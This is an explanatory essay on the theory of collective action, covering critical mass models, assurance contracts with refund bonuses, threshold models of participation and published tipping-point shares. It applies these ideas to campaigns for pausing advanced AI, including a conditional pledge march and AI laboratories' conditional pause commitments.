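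Marwell and colleagues built a model of such an organiser. They imagine cities that have just ordered their employees to live within the city limits, each with 400 employees who live outside and want an exemption. One of these employees can ask coworkers she knows to sign an agreement under which each will contribute a certain amount, but only if enough others do. She pays the cost of asking, which is C per recruit, so k recruits cost her kC. She is willing to organise if the exemption's value to her, multiplied by the chance of success that her recruits' contributions produce, is greater than kC.

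The average employee has 6% of the resources needed for certain victory, so it takes 17 average recruits to guarantee a win. Marwell and colleagues first gave everybody in a city the same number of contacts, between one and ten, so nobody could recruit 17 people. In 21% of cities an organiser gained some chance of success, and in the other 79% nothing happened.

Next, they gave a few employees many more contacts than the rest, keeping the typical number the same. The share of cities in which nothing happened fell to 37%, and 11% now won with certainty. Most employees still knew too few people to organise anything, but a city needs only one good organiser. By the same formula as for group size, if each of 400 employees has a 1% chance of being able to organise the others, the chance that at least one of them can is over 98%.

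When employees also differed in interest and resources, the results became more extreme. The share of cities certain to win rose from 11% to 19%, and the share in which nothing happened rose from 37% to 50%. Unequal resources tended to help cities that would otherwise have failed and hurt those that would otherwise have been certain to win, as expected from the point about averages.

The researchers had not expected centralised ties to help so consistently. They traced the effect to what they call selectivity. An organiser who has the resources to approach only a few of her contacts approaches those who can give the most. The more people she knows, the more likely she is to know two or three very large contributors. Organising costs therefore mattered only half as much in the cities where resources were most unequal as in those where they were least unequal.

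All this assumes that the organiser knows exactly what everybody would give, so she never starts a campaign that fails. Oliver and Marwell (1992) point out in *Mobilizing Technologies for Collective Action* that real organisers know far less. A small contribution matters so little to the person making it that the decision can depend on whether it is raining, whether friends are going or whether the envelope is already addressed. Activists therefore waste effort on people who never respond, and can't predict even the total response with much confidence. If an organiser has no information and asks people at random, she can't be selective, and knowing many people helps only because it lets her ask more people.

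An organiser with limited time has to choose between asking more people and finding out whom to ask. Suppose she has 20 hours to raise money for the $125 program from the skewed group of 1,000 users, and each request takes an hour. If she asks 20 people at random, she can expect to raise only $100. The nine most generous users would give the full $125, so she could spend up to 11 hours finding out who they are.

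Oliver and Marwell describe a 1991 model, developed with Ralph Prahl, that treats this choice more generally. They define a campaign's reach as the number of people it mobilises, and measure its selectivity by those people's average interest or resources. On an accelerating curve, a campaign achieves nothing unless both its reach and its selectivity exceed a minimum. Above those minimums, it gains more by recruiting additional people, or people with more resources, than by looking for people who care even more. In other work, they found that information about potential contributors is more useful when those people are more unequal, and that there is always a point at which an organiser should widen her circle and learn more about the people in it instead of recruiting further from her existing contacts.

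### Starting a campaign among equals

Centola objects that this theory takes for granted the critical mass it should explain. Rich and interested people still have to discover who else is interested and agree on a plan, which is harder in a large population. He also thinks large contributors are better suited to some goods than others. A few of them can pay for a hospital or a library, but they can't replace thousands of people in a strike or march.

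In Centola's model, everyone has the same amount to contribute and only their interest differs. People can form small coalitions whose members act only if all the others do. In a population of 1,000 facing an S-shaped curve, the first contribution does so little that, by his formula, somebody would have to value the whole good at about 1,800 times the cost of contributing to make it alone, and nobody does. The eighth contribution falls on a slightly steeper part of the curve and is worth making for anyone who values the good at about 1,050 times the cost, as around ten people do. Each of them is willing to join if seven others join too, so a coalition of eight can start the campaign, and everyone else's contributions then fall on a steeper part of the curve.

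The number of people needed depends on jointness of supply, which Centola measures on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, half the population has to form a coalition before collective action starts, but the share falls to 19% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.2. At 0.5, a coalition of between 8 and 25 people can mobilise a population of 20,000. These results seem encouraging, since laws have high jointness.

However, Centola's formula also lowers the number of contributions needed to produce the good as jointness rises. With complete jointness, a single contribution would produce almost all of it. A real law can benefit everybody equally and still cost $10 million to win. His figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people it takes to start an expensive campaign.

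Ten willing people in a population of 1,000 may not know one another. Centola placed his 1,000 people on a grid and gave each of them 24 neighbours, the only people they could choose as partners. He varied homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Coalitions of four or more never formed when interest was unrelated to position on the grid, but coalitions of eight formed in more than 80% of runs when neighbours had very similar levels of interest.

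Some earlier models suggested that too much homophily was harmful, because keen people would talk only to one another and the campaign would never spread beyond their circle. Centola avoids this problem by assuming that the whole population can see what the coalition has achieved. If nobody noticed their work, a group of like-minded activists would still be unable to spread the campaign.

Centola then replaced some ties between neighbours with ties to people elsewhere in the population. Sociologists often call these weak ties, because they tend to link acquaintances rather than close friends. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) explains that weak ties let information travel quickly because they connect distant parts of society. But as Centola added more of them, the success rate for coalitions of eight fell from over 80% to nearly zero. The willing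 people no longer shared the same neighbours, so they could not assemble a full coalition.

Macy had reached a more favourable view of weak ties in 1991. In his models of people who learn from experience, the start of cooperation can depend on several people happening to contribute at the same time. Centola's results agree with Macy's when a coalition needs only two members. A person looking for one partner does no worse with contacts in many different places, and slightly better if interest is scattered randomly. But a person looking for seven partners who must all trust one another's promises needs a close-knit circle. Weak ties may therefore be more useful for spreading a campaign or finding a single ally than for forming a group of founders.

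Marwell and colleagues offer another explanation of why weak ties sometimes seem to help. Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties connect otherwise separate cliques. Marwell and colleagues think it matters more that many weak ties lead to the same person. Residents who all know the same parish priest are easier to mobilise than residents with the same number of ties spread across many people, because the priest can approach the right few among them. Everybody in Centola's model starts with 24 neighbours and nobody has hundreds, so the model leaves out well-connected organisers, who could perhaps gather eight willing people who had never met.

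That organiser also has to care about the cause. In a model by Kim and Bearman, which Oliver and Marwell summarise, people become more interested when keen contacts contribute and less interested when indifferent ones do not. Collective action occurs in the model only if the people with more interest also tend to be more central in the network.

Studies of actual movements offer some evidence that both kinds of network matter. Opp and Gern, whom Centola cites, studied the East German protests of 1989 and concluded that circles of friends, colleagues and neighbours helped people overcome the danger of acting first, because they could speak fairly freely among people they trusted. Ohlemacher studied citizens' campaigns in Germany and stressed what he called social relays, networks that put strangers or previously separate groups in contact. These studies make the mechanisms plausible, but they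 don't test the models' numerical predictions. Oliver and Marwell acknowledge that their theory lacks detailed empirical support.

### Depending on a few large donors

A rich donor can pay a campaign's start-up cost alone. Oliver and Marwell observe that $1,000 buys the same things whether it comes from one person or a thousand, whereas the value of an hour of work depends on who does it. Donations can also pay a few people to work full time, which suits some of a campaign's most important tasks. Lobbyists have to get to know legislators and earn their trust, so Oliver and Marwell think one full-time lobbyist is much more effective than twenty people who each give two hours a week. Donors can also pay for mailings and events that attract small contributions, which help the campaign grow beyond its large donors.

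But they can't buy a crowd. A march has an effect because of how many people chose to come, and Oliver and Marwell argue that paying each marcher $20 would destroy that effect. Even for routine tasks, money is a poor substitute for volunteers. Most people want steady jobs rather than two hours of work now and then, and a professional who would stuff envelopes for a good cause may be insulted by an offer of low wages to do it. Oliver and Marwell base this on white, middle-class activists in the late twentieth-century United States, and casual paid work may be more welcome elsewhere.

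The kind of resources a campaign has can also affect what it tries to do. Oliver and Marwell argue that activists choose goals, tactics and ways of raising resources in combination. A campaign with ample money and few volunteers is therefore likely to favour research, advertising and lobbying. It may become good at these without building the large turnout that seems to matter most for getting an issue onto the agenda. Oliver and Marwell also note that professional organisations that raise money often prefer goals with no clear end point, partly because such goals justify their permanent existence. "Making a technology safe" would suit such an organisation better than passing a particular bill.

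Outside money does not seem to explain how large movements arise. Oliver and Marwell's critical mass comes from within the aggrieved population. They contrast it with the idea that movements depend on outside resources, which they say has done badly in empirical research, citing two studies of the Black movement in the United States. They therefore give more weight to a few wealthy or dedicated people who share the grievance than to a sponsor who does not.

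A campaign with few donors can also lose its income suddenly. Suppose a single donor pays for everything and has an 80% chance of continuing each year. The chance that the campaign still has any income after five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If ten donors each pay a tenth and decide independently with the same odds, the campaign still keeps about 33% of its income on average, but the chance of losing all of it falls from 67% to about 2%.

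Donors may not decide independently. If they belong to the same circle, follow the same advisers or made their money in the same industry, they may all stop giving at once. The close ties that made them easy to recruit would then make the campaign almost as fragile as if it had one donor.

A large group of supporters offers some protection against the loss of a large donor, because it probably contains others who could give nearly as much. In the skewed group of 10,000 users, seven people can still pay for the $125 program if the one who would have given $22 drops out. But the organiser has to know who they are, and a campaign that has always relied on one donor may never have looked for them.

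## Pledges that bind only if others join

A group without a rich donor may still cover a campaign's start-up cost if enough of its members promise to give together. Oliver and colleagues call this an "all or none" contract. In their school example, some homeowners agree to pay stated amounts into the legal fund by a deadline. If any of them fails to pay, the fund dissolves and the others get their money back.

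### How a contract changes the decision

One of the homeowners, Jones, would lose $30,000 if the school closed, and he has $10,000 to give. The production function accelerates so steeply that his $10,000 would give an empty fund only a 0.0156 chance of saving the school. That chance is worth $468 to him, so he would end up $9,532 worse off. To break even, he would need a stake equal to his contribution r divided by the chance P(r) that it buys:

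r/P(r) = $10,000/0.0156 = $641,026

If Jones knew that his gift would lead others to give the remaining $90,000, he could expect to come out $20,000 ahead. But to know this, he would have to work out how one neighbour would respond to his gift, how the next would respond to that neighbour's, and so on. Oliver and colleagues found these chains of reasoning too complex to model.

Under a contract, nobody else pays unless Jones does, so he can simply weigh his $10,000 contribution (r) against everything the fund achieves. If the signers' pledges total G dollars and raise the chance of success by t(G), he breaks even with a stake of r/t(G). A contract for $100,000 makes success certain, so any stake above $10,000 is enough. If the signers can pledge only $80,000, the chance is 0.56 and he needs a stake of $17,857. Jones has $30,000 at stake, so he should sign in either case.

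The contract also removes the $20,000 limit on what 1,000 owners with equal stakes would give. Fifty of them could each put in $2,000 and save $20,000. None of them has to be unusually rich or devoted, although somebody still has to draw up the contract and collect the signatures.

The signers must also keep their word. Oliver and colleagues mention three things that could ensure this: contributions that people can take back, a third party that enforces the agreement, and a very high level of trust. Workers in a wildcat strike, which starts without official union backing, can take back their contribution by returning to work if too few colleagues walk out with them, but someone who has already flown across the country for a march can't take back the trip.

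### Free riders and refund bonuses

Jones has to sign because the contract needs every neighbour and the fund collapses without him. If the contract needed only some of them, he could leave it to the others. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A resident may stay at home because she fears too few others will come and her work will be wasted, or because she expects the others to build the dike without her.

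The mayor can remove a resident's fear of working in vain by promising that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. This promise is an assurance contract, but a resident who stays at home still gets a dry house without working. The mayor could instead promise to start only if everyone takes part. That makes free riding impossible, but a single refusal would stop the work and leave the town to flood. Unanimity is an unrealistic condition in a large group. Even if each of a million people were independently 99.9999% certain to sign, the chance that all of them would sign would be only about 37%.

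A contract that would benefit everyone can also fail because people expect others not to sign. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects the others to refuse will not bother, which gives them a reason to refuse too.

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur promises to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes a simple case from Tabarrok, in which ten people each value a public good at $100 and it costs $800 to provide. Suppose the contract requires all ten to pay $80 each, and the bonus is $5. The table shows one person's gain or loss in dollars.

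| | The other nine all agree | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She gives $80 unconditionally | 20 | −80 |
| She signs an ordinary assurance contract | 20 | 0 |
| She signs a contract with a refund bonus | 20 | 5 |
| She refuses | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, she does better by signing, whatever she expects the others to do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. If all ten see this, they all sign, and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with two colleagues.

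A national campaign is a harder case because the entrepreneur doesn't know what the law is worth to each person. In Tabarrok's model of this situation, if each person's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum, the most profitable contract requires about half the people to sign and succeeds only half the time. The entrepreneur's expected income after bonuses is the value of the good to the least keen signer, multiplied by the number of signatures required and by the chance that exactly that many people sign.

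If a million people each value a law at between $0 and $100, this comes to $50 × 500,000 × 0.0008, or about $20,000, although the law is worth $50 million to them in total. With 10,000 people, it would be about $2,000, so a hundred times as many people raise only ten times as much money. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts therefore can't raise much unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

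### A march that needs 100,000 pledges

Campaigners against advanced AI have tried a conditional pledge without a bonus. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. The *March to Stop Superintelligence* page on the book's website asks readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty against building it. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they say large marches can be very powerful but small ones can send the wrong message. They aim to give at least a month's notice except in an emergency.

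At the end of May 2026, the page listed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 people had asked for updates. MIRI was still inviting people to pledge in August. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, written when the count was 711, the page's designer hoped that more than 1,000 pledges would make the march look possible and help the number snowball. The May count was too close to 1,000 to show whether that would happen. But a visitor who sees 1,056 pledges and a target of 100,000 has good reason to think the march won't take place, and the page offers no bonus for pledging anyway.

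Some readers of the designer's post suggested starting with a march of 10,000. One pointed to the Moscow protests of 2011, where more people came to the next big rally after seeing that the first had been safe. The designer replied that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, and that both would depend on favours from famous people that the organisers could not easily ask for twice. Another reader was willing to fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. A lower target is easier to reach but loses people who will travel only for a huge crowd. The organisers could perhaps avoid this choice by letting each person name the smallest march they would join.

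A pledge to march is also much weaker than a payment into a legal fund. It requires no deposit and has no deadline, so someone could sign years before learning the date. One reader objected that even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all dates would be possible. The designer expected most people outside their own circle to treat the pledge only as a promise to make a good-faith effort. If half of those who pledge turn up, 100,000 pledges will produce a march of 50,000, so someone who wants to join a crowd of 100,000 should require 200,000 pledges.

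A refund bonus would make this worse. Tabarrok's signers have to pay if the contract succeeds, but nobody can enforce a pledge to march. People who expected the target to be missed could sign for the bonus with no intention of going to Washington.

Unconditional signatures have been much easier to collect. By July 2026, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opposes a rush to build superintelligence, had 71,390 signatories. The condition may not explain the difference, because the march also requires travel and its page asks readers to back a much bleaker prediction. One reader agreed with the march's general aim but not with the claim that everyone would die. The organisers have therefore found many people who share their concern, but they have not yet shown that these people can agree to join an initial effort as large as a march of 100,000.

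### A pause that every laboratory must join

Companies that develop AI can also make conditional pledges. Each may prefer a slower race but fear losing ground if it slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this position as a prisoner's dilemma. The protest group Stop the AI Race makes a single demand on its website, quoted in the Financial Express (2026). It wants the head of every major AI laboratory to publicly commit to pausing development of frontier models, the most advanced ones, if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same".

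The group's founder, Michaël Trazzi, made this demand of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis during a hunger strike in September 2025 (Dazed, 2025). The novelist Sloan joined a later march because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it.

If the companies trusted one another's promises, the pledge would turn their prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, like the dike that needs every resident. Unanimity is more realistic for a few companies than for a million people, but it still gives each company a veto. If seven laboratories had to sign and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, all seven would sign only 21% of the time.

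The veto also lets an executive who is sure that one rival will refuse commit to a pause without expecting to carry it out. In January 2026, Hassabis answered "I think so" to a question about a collective pause. According to Stop The AI Race's page for a march in March (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said that he would agree to pause if coordination were possible. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) objects that what executives expect to do is not a commitment, and points out that Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its own safety policy.

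Some critics want the companies to stop without waiting for one another. The blogger Zvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people who are building something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and should tell the others to stop too. Alexander, another blogger, supports work towards a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. If it does, he wants companies that take the danger seriously to still be in the race. They disagree partly about whether stopping alone is wasted effort or sets an example that others will follow.

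A laboratory that wants to keep its promise must also be able to tell whether its rivals are keeping theirs. Jones can check the balance of the legal fund, but an AI company can't easily see what its competitors are training. Stop the AI Race therefore wants independent auditors to check compliance. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

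Even the signers of this request did not agree on a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signer from Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within a span of nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei had published a plan under which outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and the companies and democratic governments would agree on standards and limits before seeking a deal with authoritarian states. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators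 without waiting for the others, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Anthropic's commitment went further than a conditional promise on verification. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller concession than pausing, and DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* notes that Amodei ranked a full pause as the hardest agreement for governments to reach.

The executives may also have had other reasons to agree. An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said that Amodei's essay strengthened the reputation for safety that Anthropic was about to pitch to investors in its share offering. Past signatures are also a reason for caution. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* notes that Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and later created his own AI laboratory. His signature was a poor guide to what he would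 do, though he broke no pledge, because he had not promised to stay out of the race if others continued.

Stop the AI Race has increasingly turned to governments, which could enforce a pause that companies only promise. In September, it asked San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to impose a pause within the city. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* reports that in November the campaign called on the leaders of the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. With an enforceable treaty, companies would not have to rely on one another's promises, but campaigners would first have to persuade two rival governments to sign it.

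## Thresholds for joining, and whether a fixed share of the population is enough

One reader of the plan for a march in Washington was willing to fly there to join 100,000 people, but probably not to join 10,000. Unless the others are bound by a pledge, someone like this can only wait and see how many take part. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* analyzes what happens in a group where almost everyone is waiting for others to join, but the number they are waiting for varies from person to person.

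Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the point where she thinks the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. In his main example, a riot, the cost falls as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Instigators have a threshold of zero and will break a window even if they are alone. Cautious people may wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd has joined. Someone who cares little about the cause but has nothing to lose can have the same threshold as someone who cares a great deal but could lose her job.

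The owners in the school example behave as if they had thresholds only when the production function accelerates. When it decelerates, they stop giving once others have given enough. In Granovetter's basic model, by contrast, nobody stays out because too many others have already joined.

### Two nearly identical crowds

Granovetter imagines 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in, the person with a threshold of 2 then sees two, and the riot spreads until all 100 have joined.

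He then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker.

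Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that everybody in a group of 100 will join only if, for every whole number L from 0 to 99, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. The second crowd fails this condition at L = 1, because only the instigator has a threshold that low. A group of 100 people who would each join as soon as one other person did would fail at L = 0, although they are much more willing to join on average than either of Granovetter's crowds.

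A poll in which most people favour regulating a technology is therefore weak evidence that a campaign for it will grow. The poll supports premise 1, that many people have an interest in regulation, but growth depends on whether enough of them would join at each stage. If too few would join at even one early stage, the campaign can stop growing.

### Where participation settles

Let r be the share of the population taking part, and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or lower. If r take part now, F(r) will take part at the next step, so participation stops changing when

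F(r) = r

An equilibrium such as this one is stable if the slope of F there is below one, and a tipping point if the slope is above one. Suppose that ten extra people turn up by chance, and that people leave again if participation is below their threshold. If the slope is 0.75, the ten become seven or eight at the next step, then five or six, and participation sinks back to where it was. If the slope is 1.2, the ten become twelve, then fourteen, and growth continues.

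Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, provide an example with exact answers. A share s of the population are instigators. Everybody else has a threshold somewhere between 0 and 100%, most often near 50%. In a very large population, participation settles where

r = s + (1 − s)(3r² − 2r³)

The table shows the solutions for four values of s.

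| Instigators | Participation stops at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 44% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% |
| 11% | 22% | 28% |
| 12% | 100% | None |

With 10% instigators, participation stops at 17%, where the slope is 0.75. If outside effort then raised it above the tipping point of 33%, where the slope is 1.2, everybody would eventually join. More instigators lower the tipping point, and once they exceed one ninth of the population, the campaign no longer needs outside effort. Going from 10% to 11% instigators adds only about six points of participation, but going from 11% to 12% adds 78, and the organisers could not have predicted this jump from the earlier growth.

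*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* credits Schelling with a similar finding, that one population can have several equilibria. The same people with the same opinions may therefore sustain either a tiny campaign or a huge one.

The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the number of instigators. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. About four people end up rioting when the standard deviation is 12, but almost everybody does when it is 13. The two crowds are hard to tell apart, since about 11% of the first and 12% of the second have thresholds of 10 or lower. Granovetter found that the jump comes at a standard deviation of about 12.2, where the number of rioters goes from about six to nearly 100. If the spread keeps increasing, the number falls towards 50, because more and more people have thresholds too high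 for them ever to join.

He could find no sociological explanation for so large an effect from so small a change. The effect follows entirely from how many others each person waits for before joining. A campaigner trying to explain why only one of these crowds rioted would probably look, mistakenly, for a difference in their grievances or leaders.

### Chance and the size of the group

A real crowd is a sample of the people who might have come. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and each crowd consists of 100 random residents. Granovetter calculated that a crowd has a 37% chance of containing no instigator, and a 14% chance of containing one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So in about half of all crowds, at most one person riots, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly mirrored the city. Friendships within the crowd can also disrupt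 the chain, because people pay more attention to their friends than to strangers.

According to a formula by Ishikawa and Fontanari, the chance of a complete cascade, in which everybody joins, equals the share of people who are instigators from the start. This applies when each person's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. One instigator in a crowd of 100 has a 1% chance of bringing in everybody, and ten have a 10% chance.

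In the other example, where one ninth is the critical share of instigators, chance matters most when the actual share is close to one ninth. The range of shares over which chance decides the outcome shrinks roughly with the square root of the population, so it is about ten times narrower for a million people than for 10,000. In a group of a few hundred, passing the critical share improves the odds of growth but doesn't guarantee it. An organisation that makes the same appeal in 20 towns should expect it to fail in some of them by bad luck, which doesn't show that people there care less.

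Granovetter's people also follow their thresholds exactly. Someone with a threshold of 20 never joins a crowd of 19, however long she waits. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability. If T is a person's threshold and L the current level of participation, both in per cent, her chance of taking part at the next step is

p = 1/(1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

A person's chance of joining is 50% when participation is exactly at her threshold, 12% when it is ten points below, and 0.7% when it is 25 points below. People can also drop out, and they are less likely to do so as participation rises.

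Macy and Evtushenko found that this makes the outcome for the group easier to predict. They simulated 100 groups of 100 people, with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, Granovetter's critical value. When everybody followed their threshold exactly, nearly everybody joined in a quarter of the groups, and participation failed to spread in the rest. With the random element, participation reached 100% in all the groups within about 25 steps. If nobody in a group has a threshold of 1, somebody with a threshold of 5 soon joins anyway and fills the gap. People also drop out at random, but once participation is well above their thresholds, they soon come back.

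The effect depends on the size of the group. If 1,000 people are all 25 points short of their thresholds, about seven of them will still join at the next step. If there are only ten people, probably none will. In the simulations, groups of ten remained unpredictable, while groups of 1,000 reached full participation within ten steps. Some large groups got started without instigators, because a few people joined at the right time even though their thresholds hadn't been met. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that the leader of a small group should make sure the instigators turn up, while the leader of a large one should raise general enthusiasm and be patient.

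That advice may be too hopeful for a national campaign. In a country of 50 million adults who are all 25 points short of their thresholds, a 0.7% chance of joining means about 350,000 people join at the first step, before anyone else has. That is about five times as many as had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* by July 2026, even though signing takes far less effort than most kinds of participation. The simulations therefore probably assume much more random participation than a campaign for regulation can expect. Random participation also doesn't always lead to full participation. When Macy and Evtushenko spread thresholds evenly from 0 to 99 and removed one at random, random participation made the results more consistent, but average participation stayed at around half.

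### Rival movements

Most technologies attract several campaigns at once, which may want different remedies and compete for the same supporters. *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) extends Granovetter's model to this case. Everyone starts alone, and a person's threshold is now the size of the smallest group she would join. She picks at random among the groups that meet her threshold and never leaves the one she joins.

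If nearly everybody is easy to recruit, no large movement forms. In the extreme case, where people will join a group of any size, half the groups are pairs. As thresholds rise, small groups find it harder to recruit and one movement grows larger than the rest. Its share of the population is largest just before thresholds become evenly spread between the smallest group and the largest possible one. If thresholds rise further, the movement collapses, because hardly anybody will join a group while it is small and so nearly everyone stays alone.

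The result is different if people draw a new threshold each time they consider joining. Even when most people are hard to recruit, somebody is then willing to join a small group at any moment, and large groups recruit much faster than small ones. Above a certain level of resistance, one movement recruits everybody. Ishikawa and Fontanari think fixed thresholds are more realistic over the life of a movement.

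If the model is right, eager supporters can divide a cause, because people who will join a group of any size are as useful to a founder's rivals as to the founder. How far this applies depends on what the groups ask for. Petitions hardly compete for signatures, since a supporter can sign five. Competition is stronger for full-time staff and large donations, because a person can work full-time for only one organisation and few people give large sums to several.

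### Thresholds that nobody can see

To use any of these models for prediction, a campaigner would need to know people's thresholds before they act. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) raises this problem about explanations of the uprisings in Eastern Europe in 1989 and the Arab world in 2011. The economist Timur Kuran had argued that citizens of authoritarian states hide their discontent until they see enough others express it. Slee replies that before an uprising, a country whose people hide their discontent looks just like one whose people are content, so the explanation works only in hindsight.

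Slee also questions the assumption that people join large protests because they are safer. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, because a government that can ignore a small protest may feel it has to crush a large one. People might instead join because large protests matter more. That motive could also apply to a legal campaign for regulation, where few supporters risk arrest. It fits the finding that students were more willing to join protests they thought would succeed.

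More broadly, he complains that such models leave out organisations, symbols and group identity because these are hard to simulate. Organisations can change people's thresholds. A trade union that hires coaches to a march makes it easier to attend, and members may go because the union asked them to, whatever the size of the crowd.

A campaign can still estimate the slope near its current size by asking new members what made them join. If 1,000 members bring in 800 more, who bring in 640, and so on, growth will stop at about 5,000. If they bring in 1,200, growth will continue for as long as the slope stays above one. The estimate will be too high if people credit a friend when they actually joined because of the news. It also applies only to the campaign's present size, and the slope may be quite different with ten times as many members.

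### Three shares that campaigners cite

Unlike these models, three published figures seem to give a share of the population that is enough whatever people's thresholds are. The figure of 3.5% comes from research by the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth on campaigns to overthrow governments or win territory. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) reports 10% from a computer simulation, and *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports 25% from an experiment.

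| | 3.5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 | Simulated conversations | Ten online groups of 20 to 30 people |
| Who makes up the share | Everybody at the campaign's largest event | People who argue for one opinion and never change it | The researchers' confederates, who always use a new name |
| Outcome | The government falls or the territory wins independence | Everybody else soon adopts the opinion | Most of the others adopt the name |

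None of the outcomes is a new law. Nor is any of the three figures the tipping point of a campaign.

### 10% and the spread of an opinion

In the simulation by Xie and colleagues, each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of her opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop any other. If he doesn't, he adds it to the one he has. The committed people hold A and never change, while everybody else starts with B. A listener who holds only B can therefore switch to A after hearing it twice.

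In any finite population, everyone eventually ends up holding A, because only A's committed supporters never change their minds. How long this takes depends on their share of the population. Below a critical share of 9.8%, the time grows exponentially with population size, so in a large country the change would practically never happen. Just below that share, about 65% of people still hold only B. Above it, the time grows so slowly that a million people need only about twice as long as 1,000.

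The critical share is low partly because people in the model change their minds easily. Xie and colleagues say their model suits situations where switching is easy or is not a deliberate choice. Nobody in the model has a reason to prefer B, and B has no committed supporters, though in a dispute over regulation the companies facing restrictions would certainly supply some. Network Dynamics Group's *Creating Critical Mass* points out that the model also leaves out people's preference for conforming to the majority. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports that the critical share ranges from 10% to 40% when people differ in how committed they are.

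In a country of 50 million adults, the simulation's 10% would be about five million people who argue for regulation whenever they raise the subject and never change their minds. A campaign that finds 10% support in a poll has not reached that share, because most people who tell a pollster they favour a law neither argue for it that consistently nor hold their view that firmly.

Even if everyone agreed, people could still free ride. The simulation could at most support premise 1, by showing how more people might come to have an interest in regulation.

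It does suggest that a minority that never gives way can have more influence than its numbers imply, provided that nobody on the other side is equally stubborn. It also shows that progress is hard to judge from visible changes in opinion. Committed groups of 8% and 9% would both seem to be making no progress, although the second is much closer to the critical share.

### 25% and the names of faces

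Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups. In each round, every member met a random partner, and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own partners' choices and did not know how large the group was. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

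In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the members. A few of the others tried the new name, but by the last round only 6% of them were using it on average. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the members, and between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the others adopted it.

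A quarter of a group can get the other three quarters to switch names, even when everybody wants to match the majority. In the researchers' model, people remember roughly their last 12 partners and choose the name that would have matched most of them. If 25% of members use the new name, a typical person has met it three times in 12, so she keeps the old one. But by chance, about 1.4% of people will have met it at least seven times, and they switch. Everybody else then meets it slightly more often, so more people switch. If the confederates make up only 15%, about 0.07% of people have met the new name that often, which is too few to start the process. For large populations, the model puts the tipping point at 24.3%.

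Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% tipping point to apply to all conventions. In their model, the tipping point is higher when people have longer memories, though it stays well below 50%. It also rises slightly if people are attached to the old convention, as they often are outside a laboratory.

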